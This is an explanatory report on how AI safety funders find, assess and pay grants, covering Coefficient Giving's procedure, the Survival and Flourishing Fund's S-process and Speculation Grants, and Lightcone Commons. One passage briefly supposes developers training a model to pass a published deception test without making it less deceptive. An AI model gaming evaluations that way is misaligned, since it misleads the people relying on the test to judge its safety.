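Of the thirteen funders, the Astralis Foundation has the strictest rule about whose money it accepts. It refuses donations from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its budget. A group that wants to audit Anthropic can accept an Astralis grant without wondering whether an Anthropic employee paid for it. However, the rule also excludes what may become the largest new source of money in the field.

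## How grantmakers say they judge a proposal

At a funder with salaried staff, one grantmaker usually takes charge of a proposal, investigates it and argues internally for or against a grant. Coefficient Giving has described its intended procedure step by step, though individual grants can depart from it.

### From first contact to renewal

Most of Coefficient Giving's investigations begin with its own staff. A grantmaker notices a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation, and writes a short note asking senior colleagues whether to go on. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, as it stood in April 2026, this early check saves applicants from preparing detailed material for a grant that is unlikely to be made. Helen Toner managed the process around 2016, when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, she wrote that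 by the time of this check a grantmaker should try to establish what is special about the grant, what different amounts would achieve, when the applicant needs the money, who else might fund it, what results to expect and what could go wrong.

Applicants to an open call start with a short form. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), which offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas, asked for 300 words. For AI governance, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* advised applicants to spend no more than an hour on the form, and Coefficient Giving aimed to answer within three weeks. Applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether a grantmaker would investigate their proposal. Coefficient Giving closed this call on 25 January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time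 looking for gaps in the field.

A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months. The grantmaker asks what the applicant plans to do, why it would matter, what obstacles they expect and how they would use larger or smaller sums. According to *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026), grantmakers also assess the people involved, including how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. Sophie Kim is developing a course for AI safety grantmakers and drew on conversations with grantmakers.

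Grantmakers can also change a proposal. A former member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team says they can, for example, ask an applicant to expand one part of the budget and shrink another, suggest a hire the applicant had not considered, or make the second half of a grant depend on agreed milestones.

If the case still looks strong, the grantmaker writes it up for a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within one or two weeks. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described a "50/40/10 rule" for how far these leaders should defer to programme officers. Leaders had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 percent, they only had to find it easy to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10 percent could go to grants that met neither test, subject to basic checks. Applicants for many grants therefore mainly had to convince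 the programme officer.

More than 99.5 percent of the grants that pass this internal approval eventually receive money. Good Ventures or another partner does the legal checks and makes the formal decision. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits, 40 days for nonprofits elsewhere and 76 days for universities outside the United States. A new nonprofit in London would therefore need almost three weeks' more cash than one in San Francisco to cover the typical wait.

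After paying a grant, the grantmaker usually checks in about every six months by phone or with a form. Most grantees do not have to write formal reports. When a renewable grant nears its end, Coefficient Giving opens a new investigation, which focuses on progress since the last grant and is sometimes quicker than the first. An organisation that does not win a renewal has to replace the income or cut its spending by the time the grant runs out.

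### What a new organisation can offer as evidence

Coefficient Giving's governance call listed six considerations: the project's theory of change (how the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe), the applicant's track record, the applicant's strategic judgement, the project's risks, its cost-effectiveness and the scale of funding. When reading the short forms, grantmakers concentrated on the first three, so a new organisation was assessed on its track record before anyone looked closely at its cost-effectiveness.

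Founders can offer their own earlier work in place of an organisation's record. Applicants to the governance call could show other signs of promise, and researchers without a record could be considered if their project was particularly well defined. It helped to name experienced advisers or work with an established institution. Coefficient Giving's call for projects to improve high-stakes decisions listed a background in machine learning, relevant publications and an app with many users as examples of useful evidence. Toner said that if a person was strong enough, Open Philanthropy did not want to worry too much about whether the idea looked strong.

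References are a weaker substitute. A commenter on Kim's post objected that referees have little incentive to be honest, and that someone's former software engineering colleagues may not know how they would do as a founder. A small finished piece of work avoids both problems because the grantmaker can inspect it. The three hypothetical founders who want to test AI models for deceptive behaviour could run one test on a public model before applying.

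A theory of change doesn't depend on a track record, so newcomers can compete on more equal terms. For research projects, Coefficient Giving suggested asking whether any plausible result would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. It also wanted a realistic scope, often with a specific audience in mind and examples of related questions the project would not address. The three founders could name a decision their tests should affect, such as whether a company releases a model, and say who at the company would need to see the results.

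Even so, applicants may have to guess which problems a funder considers most important. Kim concluded from her conversations that large funders have no explicit written strategy to compare proposals against. She recommends that they publish ready-made project plans and judge only whether an applicant could carry one out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something similar: it pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, then helps to find funding and someone to lead the work. Under Kim's proposal, founders would not need an original idea, but funders would judge them entirely on their ability, which newcomers usually have the least evidence to demonstrate.

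Coefficient Giving asks whether the budget is reasonable for the planned work, and also considers the demands on other people, such as evaluators' and collaborators' time. A new organisation can produce as detailed a budget as an established one and explain what it would do with $300,000, $600,000 or $1 million, since investigators routinely ask how an applicant would use grants of different sizes. But it cannot show that it has finished past projects on time and within budget, which Coefficient Giving looks for when it considers general support.

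Grantmakers try to work out whether another funder would pay for the project. Toner said Open Philanthropy could contact other funders who might be interested, or offer part of the money and see whether others supplied the rest. Founders can help by listing every pending application, with amounts and decision dates, and every refusal. Refusals sometimes count in an applicant's favour. Under the governance call, the preference was to leave projects costing less than $200,000 a year to other funders, but projects those funders had refused were welcome. Refusals could also make a grantmaker wonder whether the other funders had found a problem.

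Some projects could do harm, as critics said of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. One question on Kim's list is under what circumstances a project would make matters worse. Coefficient Giving wanted applicants to identify the most serious risks and say how they would respond, rather than list every risk. One risk for the three founders is that developers could use their published test to train a model to pass it without making the model any less deceptive. The founders could offer to show the test to a few outside researchers first and keep some of its questions private.

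### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for AI in 2026 comes to about $23 million for each of the 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams. The amount per investigator is probably higher, since some of the 43 also manage colleagues or work on strategy. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a post advertising jobs at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Muehlhauser runs one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams and was trying to attract applicants, so he had reason to emphasise how much influence they would have.

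These numbers encourage larger grants. A grantmaker with $23 million to place could make 115 grants of $200,000, more than two a week, or about 12 grants of $2 million. Because investigations take one to three months, the larger grants are far easier to manage. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that legal risk and operating costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. This helps explain why Coefficient Giving preferred to leave projects under $200,000 a year to others, and why a founder who needs $50,000 depends on much smaller funders.

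The shortage also causes refusals and delays. The former member of Coefficient Giving's governance team wrote in 2026 that he had regularly seen proposals that plausibly deserved funding get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some existing grantees were also waiting for renewal or expansion, with no investigator likely to be free soon.

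Good projects may also be scarce. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back its work. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

Some readers of Muehlhauser's post doubted that grantmakers were the real constraint. One, who sometimes evaluates proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that if part-time evaluators could choose such grants well in a month or two, Coefficient Giving should be able to too, and that if they could not, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing harm and should stop.

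Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might lack money because it was looking for other donors, because its next project fell below the funding bar, or because Coefficient Giving had funded it too recently to investigate it again. He also expected the new staff to spend much of their time on strategy and on creating new organisations. Creating an organisation involves identifying a gap, designing a project to fill it and recruiting a founder, which takes far more time per dollar than assessing an application. The shortage is therefore partly a result of the kind of grantmaking Coefficient Giving has chosen, which leaves its staff less time for founders who apply uninvited.

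Another reader estimated that the field had about 50 grantmakers and 1,400 other workers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which did not seem an impossible load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and thought it more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if they had funding, because much of the job is bringing new people into the field.

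Hiring more grantmakers has been difficult despite wide interest. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its 2026 recruitment round because it had too few applications. A commenter later posted what they said was the rejection email, which put the number of applicants above 1,500. Both can be true if most applications arrived late or few applicants seemed suitable. Muehlhauser wrote that recruitment rounds often end with fewer hires than planned because too few candidates meet the standard, and managers have little time to supervise weaker ones. Several commenters thought this standard was hard to defend if it meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for a year.

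By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had tried to get more done with its existing staff. It reported that it had shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delay, and that a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It gave the example of a $10 million grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

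The funder chose that example to show its progress, and did not say how long a typical investigation now takes. Tsimerman has also won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so his ability was not in question, even though his institute was new. In July, after Coefficient Giving had begun the changes, Kim wrote that its evaluations regularly took months, although she may have been describing earlier cases. Quicker decisions would help a founder who is running out of money, but they could also favour people grantmakers already know, since a short investigation leaves less time to learn about a stranger.

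### The usual terms

Coefficient Giving typically prefers to make a small first grant to an organisation it has not funded before. Its governance call gave a usual range of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, followed by a larger grant if the work went well. If the work succeeded early, it could add money before the first grant ended. The three founders' expected spending of $600,000 a year falls within that range. Coefficient Giving will depart from this pattern when it has great confidence in a founder, as it did with Resolution's $160 million.

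Founders of a new organisation would probably have to ask for project funding. Coefficient Giving held requests for general support to a higher standard and expected an organisation's plans to resemble work it had already done well. It discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims but would consider one built around a single well-defined project. Project funding is easier for a grantmaker to assess, but it gives a young organisation less freedom to change direction if its first idea fails.

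It is hard to document how reluctant funders are to be an organisation's only supporter. Toner wrote that Open Philanthropy might pay part of a request in the hope that others would join in, but did not describe this as a rule. According to Muehlhauser, some organisations are trying to widen their range of funders, and money from other donors is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's. A new organisation with one willing funder may still need to persuade a second before it can hire everyone in its plan.

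Most unsuccessful applicants learn little about why they failed. Coefficient Giving planned to answer every short form in the governance call but give feedback on few of them, so that staff could concentrate on the best proposals. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. One of the fund's managers would have liked to give more feedback if it had about three times the capacity, but considered faster decisions more important. A founder who receives a standard refusal cannot tell whether the idea was poor, the team seemed wrong for it or nobody had time to look closely, and so does not know how to respond.

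A proposal can also fail because a donor does not want to support that kind of work. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes* said that Good Ventures seemed to have very little interest in funding right-of-centre organisations. Lobbying groups face another obstacle. American law lets 501(c)(4) organisations lobby much more than ordinary charities can, but their donors generally get no tax deduction. When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress, it said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4)s because donors' money for them was scarce.

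### Should funders use written scores?

In June 2025, the head of the Center for AI Policy published a long criticism of how AI safety funders choose grants. He was not neutral, because his organisation was closing for lack of money after several of these funders had refused to support it. But he had run competitions for homelessness grants for five years, so he could compare the two fields. He sent a draft to Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and said their corrections did not change his main point.

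He complained that these funders judged most AI governance proposals informally, without scoring them against written criteria. In the homelessness competitions, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualities that were harder to measure, and everyone could see the final ranking. He would let funders overrule such a score if they wrote down why, which he thought would stop them from favouring projects that merely appealed to them.

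The refusal letters published by the head of the centre are vague. Open Philanthropy praised the centre's work on policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying record too weak, without giving scores or benchmarks. Longview wrote that it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. The head of the centre did not know how many meetings with officials, changes to bills or press mentions would have been enough. He wrote that if he had known in 2023, he might have changed the centre's plans or declined to take on the work.

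He also searched the professional profiles of AI safety grantmakers at the five funders and found none who had worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. The closest had worked in fundraising or other roles at conventional charities. Longview employed someone who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, a large American foundation, but that person did not work on AI. The critic believed that this narrow experience and a shortage of political experience led funders to support too much research and too little advocacy.

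Most of the funders' replies come from the critic's account of their conversations. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. The critic replied with examples of foundations that publish scoring sheets. Another grantmaker warned that organisations would try to raise their scores without doing more useful work. If meetings with congressional staff earned points, an advocacy group might arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic proposed scoring the quality of meetings too, but judging quality would require some of the discretion he wanted to limit.

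A third grantmaker once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would count as 100 micro-dooms. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses.

Toner had made a more general case for judgement years earlier. She argued that a funder will struggle to make decisions that require deep knowledge of a field if many people must understand a grant before it can go ahead. In her view, a few trusted specialists can act faster and support work that has no track record or easily checked evidence. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund takes a similar view in *Our grantmaking process* and compares itself to a venture capital firm that backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed.

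This approach depends on the specialist being knowledgeable and fair. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. These ties give grantmakers useful information about some applicants but can also bias them. A written score would make it easier for colleagues to notice that a grantmaker had rated a friend's project generously, though it would not remove the bias.

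Outsiders can check parts of this criticism. Coefficient Giving had written criteria for AI governance, as the critic acknowledged, but it judged applications "holistically" and did not publish how much weight each criterion carried. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) rated each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average rating passed a threshold. They gave an overall rating rather than separate scores for each criterion. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a manager said that the fund also had no formal process for predicting specific results, which made it harder to learn from past decisions.

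The refusal letters show what funders told one applicant, but not what was in the funders' files. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had adopted an internal template for grant write-ups by 2017, and it tells prospective donors in *Custom grant portfolios* that it uses both quantitative models and qualitative assessments. Neither proves that it scores AI governance proposals, and only the funder could confirm whether it does. The 2025 survey of grantmakers' careers may already be out of date because Coefficient Giving has been hiring quickly, but anyone could repeat it using public profiles.

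Grantmakers may prefer research to advocacy for reasons other than bias. Open Philanthropy has said that it was too uncertain about the risks and remedies to back many specific policies, so it put most of its AI money into training people and producing knowledge. The tax rules that discourage gifts to lobbying groups could have the same effect. Counting researchers and advocates cannot show whether the preference comes from these reasons or from bias.

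The hardest part to test is whether written scores would lead to better grants. The critic pointed out that AI governance funders get little feedback about which grants worked, so they cannot learn much from experience. This lack of feedback also makes it difficult to design a good scoring sheet. A homelessness programme can count the people it houses, but nobody knows how much a meeting with a senator reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, or how many points it should therefore earn.

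A scoring sheet like the one used for homelessness grants could also hurt new organisations, which have no past results to score. Toner's approach lets a grantmaker support them if they can get that grantmaker's attention. Founders would gain more from published criteria that gave credit for a well-defined plan, named advisers and a successful trial, because they could prepare all three before asking for money.

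## How the S-process turns several evaluators' judgements into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel of part-time evaluators, called recommenders, to assess proposals instead of putting one grantmaker in charge of each. The recommenders state how much each further dollar to each applicant would be worth, and software turns their answers into recommended grants. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for simulation, because recommenders and donors can change their inputs and see how the grants would change.

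### From application to grant

Organisations can apply at any time of year and enter the next round that opens. The evaluators change from round to round, so an organisation that fails to get a grant will probably have different evaluators the next time it applies.

Each evaluator reads applications and draws a curve for each one they want to support. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount. It normally falls, since the first $100,000 might pay a founder's salary while the fifth $100,000 might only add to reserves. The evaluators then meet several times, vote on which applications to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

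The donors also draw curves, which show how valuable it would be to let a particular evaluator direct another dollar. If a donor trusts an evaluator's first few choices but doubts they could find good uses for more money, the curve starts high and drops steeply.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the software then lets the evaluators take turns handing out small sums until the money runs out. At each turn, the sum goes to the applicant for which the evaluator values an additional dollar most, given what that applicant has already received.

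The donors can adjust or ignore the results. In late 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give the group $1 million.

### A worked example

Suppose a donor has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ada and Ben, equally. Three organisations apply: an established laboratory, a policy institute, and the start-up whose three founders want to test AI models for deceptive behaviour. To keep the example short, the software allocates $100,000 at a time. The next table shows how highly each evaluator values the first, second and third $100,000 for each applicant, on a scale from 0 to 10.

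| Applicant | Ada | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 6, 4 | 8.5, 7, 5 |
| Institute | 9, 7, 6 | 6, 5, 3 | 7.5, 6, 4.5 |
| Start-up | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 3 | 4, 3.5, 1.5 |

Ada goes first. At each turn, the money goes to the applicant with the highest remaining value for the evaluator whose turn it is.

| Turn | Evaluator | Laboratory | Institute | Start-up | $100,000 goes to |
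|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | 10 | 9 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ben | 6 | 6 | 8 | Start-up |
| 3 | Ada | 8 | 9 | 0 | Institute |
| 4 | Ben | 6 | 5 | 7 | Start-up |
| 5 | Ada | 8 | 7 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 6 | Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | Institute |

Each applicant ends up with $200,000, and the result would be the same if Ben went first. If the donor had followed the average scores instead, the laboratory and the institute would have received $300,000 each. The start-up would have received nothing, because its best average score, 4, is lower than the 4.5 for the institute's third $100,000.

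Ada thinks the start-up is worthless, but she cannot veto its grant. She can only persuade Ben to change his curve or persuade the donor to trust Ben less. If Ben had only one turn out of six, the start-up would still get $100,000.

An applicant that everyone mildly likes can do worse than one that divides opinion. If both evaluators gave a fourth applicant 4.5, it would have a higher average than the start-up but receive nothing, because the evaluator would have something better to fund at every turn. The fund says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that its recommendations do not represent the group's average opinion.

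The amount an evaluator gives is also a poor guide to their preferences. Ben rates the laboratory above the institute at every level of funding, yet he gives the laboratory nothing because Ada has already funded the part he values most.

This is easier for an unfamiliar organisation than persuading a committee. The organisation needs one evaluator whom the donors trust and who thinks funding it is a better use of the next dollar than funding anything else still short of money. That evaluator may be hard to find, however, because the fund only requires evaluators to skim each eligible application.

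### What the 2025 grants show

The 2025 results fit this design, although they do not show how individual evaluators chose. The fund divides its evaluators into panels called tracks. The Main Track has six people. The Freedom Track has three and is concerned with concentrations of power. The Fairness Track also has three and is concerned with using AI to help disadvantaged people. The software also creates a simulated evaluator by averaging everyone's curves.

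The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists how much of each of the 88 grants came from each track and from the simulated evaluator. Thirty came entirely from one track, including a $200,000 grant to AI Safety Camp, a training programme, from the Freedom Track. These 30 grants averaged about $151,000, compared with about $390,000 for all 88, so an applicant backed by only one track could get funded but usually received less.

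The simulated evaluator gave nothing to 57 of the 88, but some of them might still have received grants based on an average score. This evaluator directed only about a tenth of the money, and by the time its turns came, other evaluators may already have given an applicant enough.

Evaluators who strongly object to a grant can publicly disown it, and the fund marks the grant with one asterisk for each objector. In 2025, the fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio even though two evaluators disowned the grant, as its two asterisks indicate.

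In 2025, $9.71 million of the $34.33 million recommended was in matching pledges, which a recipient can collect only by raising money from other donors. Applicants who agreed to matching got a higher score, because the software counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect. A little-known organisation can improve its chances this way, but it then has to find other donors to collect the money. The fund also publishes a list of further recommendations beyond Tallinn's budget, which may help recipients find those donors.

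### Speculation Grants

To be sure of a place in the round, an application usually needs a quick grant from one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's regrantors, called Speculators, of whom there are about 40. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, gives their typical budget as $400,000 and the average as about $500,000. Together they had about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Tallinn provides the money, and he or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators.

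The ordinary application form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant. A Speculator can approve one within a week, though there is no deadline for an answer. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. The grant guarantees that the application will enter the next round.

A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. If the start-up gets $50,000 from a Speculator and the round recommends $200,000, it receives another $150,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, the start-up keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

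A small advance can lead to a large recommendation. PIBBSS, a research organisation, received a $20,000 Speculation Grant in 2025 and then a recommendation for $1,014,000 in that round. The $994,000 beyond the advance was a matching pledge.

Speculators whose choices impress the evaluators get more to spend. In the fund's own example, a Speculator with $200,000 gives $50,000 to an organisation. The evaluators later judge that this grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar were as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides how much to spend on refilling budgets, and in the example this is three times the total judged value of all the Speculation Grants. The Speculator therefore gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000. If the Speculator is also an evaluator in the round, the software leaves out their opinion of the grant.

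The reward encourages Speculators to spot good organisations early, but it also discourages them from funding applicants they admire if they expect the evaluators to dismiss them. They can still fund such applicants if they accept a smaller budget later. A newcomer may therefore need support from both a Speculator, to get into the round, and an evaluator, to be funded once there.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95 percent of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant. This figure doesn't show an applicant's chance of getting one, because it counts only applications that reached the evaluators, and a Speculation Grant is the usual way to reach them. Evaluators may also add applications without one, but rarely do. Suppose 500 organisations apply, 100 receive Speculation Grants, and evaluators add four others. Then 96 percent of the 104 evaluated applications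 have a Speculation Grant, but only 20 percent of applicants received one. If 2,000 organisations had applied and the other numbers were the same, the share of evaluated applications with a grant would still be 96 percent, but only 5 percent of applicants would have received one.

The grant-listing site Granted AI (2026) wrongly states that Speculation Grants go automatically to over 95 percent of applicants. A founder who believed this might count on money that most applicants may never get.

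### The 2026 main round

The fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round, but it recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor does not explain the whole difference, because Tallinn's share alone was above the estimate. Manifund calls this the fund's first round with more than one donor, although the Future of Life Institute had taken part alongside Tallinn in late 2023. The average grant rose to about $549,000, so the extra money went into larger grants as well as more of them.

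The results by track were far from the estimates, as they had been in 2025. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Source of recommendation | Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Simulated average | – | – | 3.58 | – | 10.40 |

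Evaluators in every track can support any eligible application, so the Freedom Track's total does not mean that half the money went to projects about freedom. In 2025, applications aimed only at freedom received just $1.11 million. The track totals probably better reflect which evaluators the donors trusted. In 2026, the three Freedom Track evaluators directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with about $2.2 million for each of the six in the Main Track, so an applicant could gain much more by convincing a Freedom Track evaluator.

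The simulated average directed 16 percent of the money, up from 10 percent in 2025. The increase gave more weight to projects with broad support and somewhat less to those with a single champion.

Survival and Flourishing Corp maintains the software and helps to organise the grants. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote in an update on 9 September that the round's process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", angered some evaluators and delayed decisions. The company had also failed to carry through some grants that evaluators had recommended. Manifund's summary of the update does not give the number of applicants affected.

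The company says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. Few applicants would break the first rule, but the second requires a judgement about how the public will react, which could count against a protest group or a blunt critic of the AI companies.

Part of the dispute concerned the Advisory Organizations Panel, which the company set up in 2026 to give opinions on grants whose likely benefits and harms people were still debating. The company invited nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and, for each, give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Four of the nine have been named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

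According to Manifund, the company says that the panel is purely advisory, with no official part in the S-process, and that its own earlier messages wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. If evaluators believed those messages, they had good reason to object, since a veto would defeat the purpose of letting one enthusiast fund a project that others dislike. Even a non-binding opinion could have this effect if the company relied on it when deciding which grants to carry through. Manifund's account does not establish whether the company did.

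The panel also raises a conflict of interest. In 2025, the fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation and $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety. The company was therefore asking recent beneficiaries of the process to comment on other applicants. They know the field well but may compete with those applicants for money. There is no public evidence that any of them gave a biased opinion.

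An applicant could lose funding even after the fund announced the results. On 3 October, three days after publishing its recommendations, the fund withdrew its recommendation for the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. It said it had learned of public statements by him, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended sum. A year earlier, the fund had recommended $258,000 for his research, with support from both the Main and Freedom Tracks.

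The fund's recommendations do not bind the donors, and it expected to pay the 2026 grants between the September announcement and the end of the year. A founder would therefore be unwise to hire on the basis of an announced recommendation alone.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, keeps the basic idea of the S-process but aims for faster rounds and fewer requirements. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) says that evaluators rank projects by how valuable additional funding would be. Donors can rank projects, evaluators or both, so a donor can follow a trusted evaluator or choose every grant personally.

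Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor is giving away $3 million and another $1 million. Both want a project to receive at least $100,000, and the smaller donor wants it to receive $150,000. They pay $75,000 and $25,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller donor pays the last $50,000 alone. As in the S-process, a project with one keen supporter can get money that others would have refused it.

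Lightcone Commons' first round was much quicker than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, which take six to eight months. It opened applications in July, closed them in late August and planned to announce recommendations two months later. Lightcone Commons first intended to hold a round every three months and now aims for one a month. The second round is due to close in mid-December.

Applicants to Lightcone Commons don't need a Speculation Grant or its equivalent. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied, and individuals can receive grants without the charitable status or fiscal sponsor that the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires of them. But evaluators don't have to look at every application, so one from a stranger can go unread. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Speculation Grant guarantees that evaluators will at least skim the proposal.

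Donors pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, with discounts for large donors. The platform keeps 3 percent, and evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct. On a $45 million round, the full fee would be $2.25 million, including $900,000 for evaluators. Paying evaluators this way rewards those who win donors' trust, but it gives evaluators less reason to spend time showing that a popular project is bad, unless donors value that work enough to give them more money to direct.

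By 1 November, fifteen evaluators had confirmed, including Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander and Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund. At least five of them are also on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's February 2025 list of Speculators: Habryka, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A founder who applies to both may therefore be evaluated by some of the same people, though the other evaluators offer a new chance.

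Donors can give budgets to regrantors, whom the platform calls "direct grantors", to fund projects that cannot wait for the next round. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project refills the grantor's budget. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor may not get the money back. Direct grants resemble Speculation Grants, except that a project can enter the round without a direct grant.

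The platform's rules for blocking and paying grants differ from what happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. Habryka promised that neither evaluators nor donors would be able to block others' grants. The platform may refuse to process a payment through its own nonprofit or company, but the donor can then pay the recipient directly. Once donors approve the final list, they commit to sending the money within two months. The platform will permanently exclude any donor who doesn't and will try to find another donor for the affected organisations.

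It is too early to say how well this works. On 1 November, the first results were more than a week overdue. Lightcone Commons had apparently made its decisions, because Manifold Markets, a forecasting website, announced that day that Lightcone Commons' donors had agreed to give it $275,000. One grant is not enough to tell whether the evaluators used their freedom to support unfamiliar organisations.

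## How projects reach funders, and the odds of an open application

The next table lists the ways a project can reach grantmakers. Most funders combine several.

| Route | Who makes the first move | Funders using it on 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Own search | The grantmaker | Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic; also the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and AISTOF, which take no applications |
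| Referral | A third person | GTR AI Safety Fund takes nominations; BlueDot introduces its seed grantees to larger funders |
| Themed open call | The founders, on the funder's subject | Coefficient Giving; Schmidt Sciences earlier in the year |
| General application | The founders, on their own subject | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund |
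| Regrantor | A person with a budget, or founders who approach one | Manifund; Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund; direct grantors at Lightcone Commons |

### How much of the money is open to applicants

The six funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026. That is 8 percent of the $1,852 million that Manifund expects from all thirteen funders in its bulletin. The figure is too low in one respect and too high in others.

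The 8 percent figure is too low because it leaves out all of Coefficient Giving's money, even though Coefficient Giving has open calls for training and mentoring programmes, events, shared offices and media. It aims to decide on these applications within three months. The team that runs the calls also accepts general applications for related work that fits none of them. Since 9 September 2026, Coefficient Giving has also had a call for founders, Project Tailwind, with a list of organisations it would like someone to start. Counting its whole $1 billion as open to applicants would raise the share to 62 percent. That is too high, since Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, but Manifund gives no breakdown by route, so the true share between 8 and 62 percent is unknown.

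The 8 percent figure is too high because $109 million of the $142 million belongs to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Anyone can apply to either, but their evaluators may never read a stranger's application. The other four funders expect to give $33 million, which is less than 2 percent of the same total. The pools also overlap. At least $29 million of the $142 million comes from Dustin Moskovitz, and BlueDot, which makes grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 as general support over three years.

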